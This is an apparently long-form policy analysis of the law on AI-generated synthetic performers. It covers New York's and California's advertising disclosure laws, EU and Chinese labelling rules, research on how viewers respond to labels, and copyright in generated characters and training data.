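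Federal law generally protects platforms from claims over what users post, except for intellectual property claims. Federal appeals courts disagree on whether that exception covers state publicity rights. In *Hepp v. Facebook* (2021), one court allowed a newsreader to sue over a dating advertisement that used her photograph. The court that covers California had earlier limited the exception to federal rights. The NO FAKES Act would resolve this disagreement for replicas by classifying the new right it creates as intellectual property.

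Two voice actors, Paul Lehrman and Linnea Sage, sued the company Lovo in New York after it sold clones of their voices under invented names. They had recorded the voice samples for what they understood to be limited purposes. In July 2025, a federal judge dismissed their trademark claims but let their claims under New York's publicity and consumer-protection laws continue.

The case is encouraging for performers who are not famous, because the judge did not require Lehrman and Sage to be as well known as Midler. It also shows how important it is to have evidence of how a clone was made. Lehrman and Sage could point to recordings they had supplied. An actor who merely hears a similar voice in an advertisement would have to show that the voice is recognisably theirs, and the company could reply that many people sound alike.

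## Laws on labelling and owning invented performers

Tilly Norwood's face isn't anyone's, so no actor can bring a claim like Lehrman and Sage's over her. *SB 1050 (Ashby)* (2026), an analysis for California legislators by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, describes this gap in state law, which covered digital replicas but not performers who don't correspond to a real person. Legislators have mostly responded by requiring labels, which inform viewers and help actors only indirectly. Whether Norwood's makers can stop other people from copying her is a separate question, mostly of copyright.

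### New York's disclosure law

New York was the first American state to require a label. The rule is in section 396-b of its General Business Law, as amended by the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2025), and took effect on 9 June 2026. A business breaks it if four things are true:

- The business deals in some property or service and, for a commercial purpose, produces or creates an advertisement for it.
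- The advertisement contains a synthetic performer.
- The business has "actual knowledge" of this.
- The advertisement does not "conspicuously disclose" it.

New York's disclosure law for advertisements defines a synthetic performer as a "digitally created asset" made or modified with generative AI or "a software algorithm". The asset must be intended to look like a human performer, but not one viewers would recognise as a particular real person. Cooley's *New York Enacts 'Synthetic Performer' Disclosure Law for Advertisements*, a law firm's commentary, points out that "software algorithm" can cover ordinary visual effects made without AI.

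Because of the last part of the definition, this section would require an advertiser to label an invented dentist in an advertisement for a dental plan, but not a licensed replica of Tom Hanks standing next to the dentist.

The knowledge requirement protects an advertiser whose agency used an AI-generated model without telling it. ArentFox Schiff's *AI Actors, Real Penalties* suggests that the agency could then be liable because it created the advertisement. But it may not be, because the duty falls on a business that advertises "any such property or service". This seems to mean the property or service the business deals in, and an agency deals in advertising rather than the product advertised. On that reading, nobody could be liable if the advertiser never asks how its agency made the pictures.

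New York's law does not define "conspicuously" or give any wording for the label. Mon (2026) reports in *NY "Synthetic Performer" Law Goes into Effect* that some advertisers plan to write "synthetic performer", while others prefer a more familiar phrase such as "AI-generated image". In *New York's synthetic performer disclosure law*, McDermott recommends following the Federal Trade Commission's standard for other advertising disclosures. Under that standard, a notice should be close to what it describes, large enough to read, and on screen long enough for people to understand it.

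The fine is $1,000 for a first violation and $5,000 for each later one. A union actor's session fee for a commercial, with benefit contributions, is about $1,056, so a single fine would not deter a company from replacing an actor. Repeated fines might, but Croke Fairchild's *New York's Synthetic Performer Disclosure Law is Now in Effect* notes that the law does not define what counts as one violation. A company that places the same unlabelled advertisement 100 times might owe $1,000 if the advertisement counts as one violation, or $496,000 if each placement counts separately.

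The law exempts audio advertisements and advertisements that use AI only to translate a human performer's speech. It also exempts promotions for films, programmes, video games and similar works, if the synthetic performer's use in the promotion is "consistent with its use in the expressive work". Media that carry an advertisement are not liable for it.

A trailer for *Misaligned* that shows Norwood in scenes from the film should therefore need no label, but a perfume commercial with Norwood would. DWT's *New York State of Mind* (2026) raises harder examples, such as a generated television character who appears in new promotional material that is not part of the show, or a film that makes clear a character is artificial when its trailer does not. The law does not settle whether "consistent" means the same character or the same impression on the audience.

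### Where the definitions differ

The 2026 film and television contract excludes a character if the producer hired a human performer for the role or a human provides the voice. The union's 2025 commercials contract also excludes characters voiced by a human, according to ILN IP Insider's *New SAG-AFTRA Commercials Contract Is Now in Effect* (2025). New York's law has neither exclusion. California's new law covers only figures that are made at least partly with generative AI and appear "prominently", according to the full text on GovBuddy's *SB 1050* (2026).

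The table applies the three definitions to some difficult cases. The entries for the two state laws are readings of the text, since courts have had little time to interpret either law.

| Figure | New York law | 2026 film and television contract | California law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generated body, human voice actor | Needs a label | Not a "Synthetic" | Needs a label if prominent |
| Filmed extra with a blemish removed | No label | Not a "Synthetic" | No label |
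| Filmed extra given an invented face by AI | Probably needs a label | Not a "Synthetic" | Needs a label if prominent |
| Realistic human made with conventional effects | Probably needs a label | Not a "Synthetic" | No label |
| Cartoon woman | Probably no label | Not a "Synthetic" | No label |
| Generated voice in a radio advertisement | Exempt | Outside this contract | Needs a label |

The contract protects jobs, so it matters whether the producer hired an actor, but the state laws protect viewers, who see the same invented face either way. An advertiser that hired Eline van der Velden to act every scene could therefore still have to label Norwood. Of California's two model labels, "this performance features a synthetic performer" would be accurate, but "no human performer is depicted" would be misleading because the figure reproduces a real woman's acting.

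It is still unclear whether New York requires labels for synthetic crowds and body parts, and Mon says many companies plan to label both to be safe. Mon finds no distinction in the law between principal performers and extras, or between a whole person and a hand modelling a watch. California's definition of "prominently" should exempt most crowds. But it includes any figure in the foreground who demonstrates the product, so a hand modelling a watch may need a label if a court accepts that a hand can be a "performer".

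### What advertisers object to

The advertising industry opposed the New York bill. Manatt's *Real or Rendered* lists the main complaints: the definition could cover standard animation and post-production, the meaning of "conspicuous" was unclear, and companies in New York would face higher costs than competitors elsewhere. The last complaint is the weakest, because ArentFox Schiff advises assuming that the law covers any advertisement New Yorkers can see, wherever the advertiser is based.

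In California, a coalition led by the technology trade group TechNet objected more fundamentally, arguing in *Floor Alert* (2026) that the bill would require labels on advertisements "that deceive no one" and that unnecessary labels would weaken the useful ones. It wanted to require labels only for uses likely to deceive a reasonable consumer about something material to the product. Robert Freund, an advertising lawyer quoted in Net Influencer's *New York AI disclosure law draws first complaints*, likewise doubts that people are harmed just because someone who looks real is invented.

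SAG-AFTRA replies that people deserve to know who is selling to them. In a letter asking New York's governor to sign the bill, union officials Damon and Bennett (2025) argued that generated humans have become indistinguishable from real ones and create opportunities for fraud. The experiments with viewers support the first claim, at least for short clips of people talking.

The fraud argument for labelling is strongest for testimonials. If an invented woman says that a cream cleared her skin in two weeks, she is describing a result that never happened. But federal rules already forbid testimonials from customers who do not exist, so the new laws add little there. Their main effect is to require labels on advertisements that make no false claim, such as one in which a generated couple eats breakfast. Few buyers would choose a different cereal because the couple was invented. A viewer who objects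 to replacing actors might, but cannot act on that objection without a label. The case for labelling such advertisements is therefore mostly about actors' work, though its supporters usually present it as consumer protection.

### California's law and federal opposition

Governor Gavin Newsom signed California's bill, SB 1050, at the union's headquarters on 16 September 2026. Duncan Crabtree-Ireland said SAG-AFTRA had helped write it (Governor of California, *Governor Newsom signs new law to protect workers*, 2026). The bill doesn't set its own start date, so it should take effect on 1 January 2027.

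Advertisers won several changes to the bill. The final law applies only to prominent figures, exempts AI used solely for accessibility features, and requires a broadcaster or platform to remove an advertisement only after receiving a court order. Advertisers did not get an exemption for audio, a requirement that the advertisement mislead somebody, or 30 days to correct a mistake before enforcement. A separate bill on synthetic performers in health advertising stalled in committee in August, according to LegiScan's *CA SB1146* (2026).

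Breaking California's law could also cost much more. The law has no actual-knowledge requirement, and prosecutors can seek up to $2,500 per violation under the state's unfair-competition law. TechNet's coalition warned that courts might count every viewing of an online advertisement as a violation. At 10,000 viewings, the theoretical maximum would be $25 million, though judges can set far lower amounts. The coalition also feared many private lawsuits. The committee's analysis suggests this is unlikely, since private plaintiffs must have lost money and can recover only a limited amount. The committee expected public prosecutors to bring almost all the cases.

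Only the state can enforce New York's law. Net Influencer, citing Bloomberg Law, reported after the summer that the attorney general's office was receiving complaints, but mentioned no penalties. In November the attorney general announced a unit for AI safety, digital scams and privacy, according to *New York creates AI enforcement unit to target scams and privacy threats* (2026). The unit may give the state more capacity for such cases. Hawaii enacted a nearly identical law in July.

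The federal government may try to stop these laws. President Trump issued an executive order intended to discourage states from regulating AI on the same day New York's governor signed the bill. Associated Press' *Ads in New York Must Now Label AI-Generated 'Synthetic Performers'* (2026) attributes the order to a concern that a patchwork of state rules could slow American companies and help China catch up. An executive order alone cannot repeal a state law. Congress would have to override the law, or a court would have to find that it conflicts with federal law or the Constitution.

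A constitutional challenge would probably rely on the First Amendment. The Supreme Court has generally let states require factual, uncontroversial statements in advertisements if these are reasonably related to preventing deception and not too burdensome. California's legislature evidently had this test in mind, because the law describes its label as "a purely factual commercial disclosure". If a court agreed with TechNet's complaint that the law covers advertisements that deceive no one, the state would have more trouble justifying the label.

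### Article 50 of the EU AI Act

The European Union's rules apply to far more than advertising. Article 50 of its AI Act divides duties between companies that make generators, which the Act calls providers, and those that use them professionally, which it calls deployers.

Makers must mark all generated or manipulated audio, images, video and text in a form that software can read, most obviously with watermarks or provenance records. This duty covers a synthetic performer as fully as a replica, because it doesn't depend on who appears. Tools that only help with standard editing or don't substantially alter the user's input are exempt. Makers must also ensure that people know when they are interacting with an AI, unless this is obvious, so the makers of a chatbot version of Norwood would have to disclose that it is an AI.

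Users have a narrower duty to disclose deepfakes clearly by the time a viewer first sees them. Both duties began to apply on 2 August 2026, but the July 2026 amendment gave makers of generators already on the market until 2 December to add their marks. Companies that break either duty can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of their worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, with lower limits for small companies.

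For works that are "evidently" artistic, creative, satirical or fictional, a user need only disclose that the generated material exists, "in an appropriate manner that does not hamper the display or enjoyment" of the work. A notice in the opening titles of *As Deep as the Grave* would probably be enough, without a caption during Val Kilmer's scenes. An advertiser might claim the same treatment for a commercial that tells a story, which is plausible if a knight fights a dragon over a chocolate bar but much less so if a woman recommends a face cream.

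It is unclear whether an invented actor counts as a deepfake. The Act defines a deepfake as generated or manipulated content that "resembles existing persons, objects, places, entities or events" and would falsely appear authentic. Norwood resembles no existing person in the ordinary sense, so on a literal reading a plain shot of her talking is not a deepfake. The French version puts "existing" at the end of the list, where it also applies to objects, places and events, which makes it harder to argue that the definition covers any realistic human.

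The rest of the list may still cover the invented performer. If she stands in Trafalgar Square holding a real bottle of perfume, the video resembles an existing place and object, and a viewer could wrongly believe that a camera recorded the scene. A regulator could reasonably decide that this is enough to require a label. But then the label would depend on the background, and the same performance in an invented kitchen might not need one. The wording fits replicas well but synthetic performers badly, the reverse of New York's law.

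### China's labels

China avoids this problem by basing the duty to label on how a video was made. Its labelling measures, in force since 1 September 2025, require both a visible label and a hidden one. Services that generate faces must add visible labels, as must those that swap faces, so the duty applies whether or not the person shown exists.

A generated video must carry a visible notice on its opening frames and in a suitable place around the player. The accompanying national standard requires the notice on the video to last at least two seconds, in letters at least 5% as high as the picture's shorter side, or 54 pixels for a vertical phone drama 1,080 pixels wide. A hidden label in the file's metadata identifies the service that generated the video.

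Platforms must check the metadata of uploads. They label a video as generated if the metadata shows it, as possibly generated if only the uploader declares it, and as suspected if neither the metadata nor the uploader indicates it but the platform finds traces of generation. Separate labels are sensible because a detector's result is much weaker evidence than a generator's own record. However, a detection error could put a "suspected" label on an actor's real performance.

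A drama studio that accepts responsibility for labelling can ask a generation service for files without visible labels, as long as the service keeps records of the request for at least six months. The studio can then edit the unlabelled footage and add the notice when it publishes. Unlike Europe's rules, these have no lighter requirement for fiction. A drama uploaded as 80 separate episodes would normally need 80 opening notices, though each would disappear after two seconds.

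### What labels do to viewers

These laws depend on viewers using the information. Clark and Lewandowsky (2026), in *The continued influence of AI-generated deepfake videos despite transparency warnings*, ran three experiments with 673 people in all. Participants watched a deepfake of a person appearing to confess to a crime or other wrongdoing, some after reading a warning that the video was fake. Most of those who read the warning still relied on the video when judging whether the person was guilty, and so did people who said they believed the warning. The researchers could not rule out other explanations in every case, but labelling a deepfake clearly does not eliminate its influence on viewers.

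A study of written messages found a similar result. In *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects*, Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2025) showed about 1,600 Americans an AI-written argument about a public policy. Some saw a label saying an AI had written it, others saw one saying a human expert had, and the rest saw no label. The messages moved opinions by nearly ten percentage points on average. More than nine in ten participants believed the labels they saw, but the labels had no significant effect on persuasion or on how accurate people thought the message was.

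In other settings, labels can reduce trust. In a 2024 experiment on news headlines, Altay and Gilardi found that readers rated headlines labelled as AI-generated as less accurate, even when the headlines were true or written by humans. The effect was about a third as large as the effect of labelling a headline false. Readers seem to have assumed that an AI wrote the whole story and no human checked it.

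None of these studies tested an invented actor in a commercial, so their results may not apply to New York's law. If the first two results carry over, viewers might know that the woman advertising a face cream is generated and still want the cream. Advertisers would then have less reason to fear the label, and actors would have less reason to expect it to bring back work. If the headline result carries over, advertisers would have an incentive to hire people, but the label would also make viewers doubt true claims about the product. Researchers could settle much of this inexpensively by showing the same commercial with and without the label and measuring belief in its claims separately from willingness to buy.

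### Who owns a synthetic performer

In the United States, copyright requires a human author. A federal appeals court confirmed this in *Thaler v. Perlmutter* (2025), where a computer scientist had named his machine as the sole author of a picture. The Supreme Court declined to hear the case in March 2026. The appeals court did not decide how much a person must contribute to count as the author when they use a generator as a tool.

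The U.S. Copyright Office concluded in January 2025 that prompts alone, however many times a user revises them, do not give the user enough control over the result to count as its author. It had earlier refused to register an image whose maker said he had used at least 624 prompts. The nearly 2,000 attempts behind Tilly Norwood therefore do not by themselves give Particle6 copyright in her face. Particle6 chose among the outputs, but the generator determined what each face looked like.

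Copyright still covers the human contributions to Particle6's work, such as a script, a backstory and the editing of a film. If a concept artist paints a character and a generator animates the painting, the artist's copyright covers whatever remains visible of the painting. Van der Velden's acting might also count as a human contribution in scenes where the software laid Norwood over a recording of her. That would protect those scenes better than it protected Norwood's face.

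Copyright can also cover a character apart from any single picture, but American courts require the character to be especially distinctive. A young British-looking actress with brown hair is a much weaker candidate than Mickey Mouse. A trademark could stop a competitor from selling its own films under the name Tilly Norwood, but not from generating a similar woman under another name. Particle6 can also keep its reference pictures and any fine-tuning files secret, but that helps only until somebody builds a good imitation from Norwood's published videos.

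Some other countries grant copyright more readily. British law gives 50 years of protection to some computer-generated works with no human author, and treats the person who made the arrangements necessary to create the work as its author. The government has consulted on abolishing this rule. In 2023 the Beijing Internet Court recognised copyright in a picture of a young woman made with the generator Stable Diffusion, because the user had chosen and adjusted the prompts and settings. A company could therefore own the copyright in an invented performer's picture in China but have trouble stopping people from copying it in the United States.

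Weak ownership rights in generated performers may help actors more than labelling does. A studio that builds a series around a star wants to control the star's image. It can sign a human star to an exclusive contract, but for a generated one it would have to rely on a trademark, the scripts and whatever an artist drew by hand.

### Training on actors' recorded work

The union's complaint about unlicensed training is also mostly about copyright, and actors are in a weak position to make that claim because studios normally own the copyright in the actors' filmed performances. In *Garcia v. Google* (2015), a federal appeals court ruled that an actress who appeared in a film for five seconds had no separate copyright in her performance. American copyright in a sound recording also doesn't cover a new recording that only imitates the voice.

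Disney and Universal sued the image generator Midjourney in June 2025, and Warner Bros. followed in September. That same month, the three studios sued MiniMax, the Chinese maker of the Hailuo video generator. The studios alleged that Midjourney and MiniMax had copied their films for training and that the generators produced their characters.

AI companies usually defend training as fair use, an exception that lets people copy copyrighted works for some purposes without permission. They argue that a model learns patterns and does not store the films. According to the California committee's analysis, that description is generally accurate, but models sometimes memorize distinctive or often-repeated material well enough to reproduce it.

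In June 2025, two federal judges in San Francisco ruled for AI companies on training with books, but for different reasons. William Alsup, in a case against Anthropic, compared the training to teaching schoolchildren to write, though he did not excuse the company's collection of pirated copies. Vince Chhabria, in a case against Meta, thought that large numbers of competing generated works could often defeat a fair-use defence, but he ruled for Meta because the plaintiffs had not produced evidence of that harm.

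Chhabria's argument fits video well, since a generated film competes with the films used to train the generator. But the argument concerns lost sales of copyrighted works. An actor who loses a role to Norwood loses wages, which copyright law does not count as harm.

Even a complete victory for the studios might therefore do little for performers. The studios would probably license their libraries for training, and under the 2026 film contract the union could ask for a meeting about the licensing money but could not insist on a share. European performers start from a better position because EU law gives them their own right over copies of their recorded performances. However, they usually transfer that right to the producer when they sign on, so any payment for the use of their performances in training still depends on the contract.
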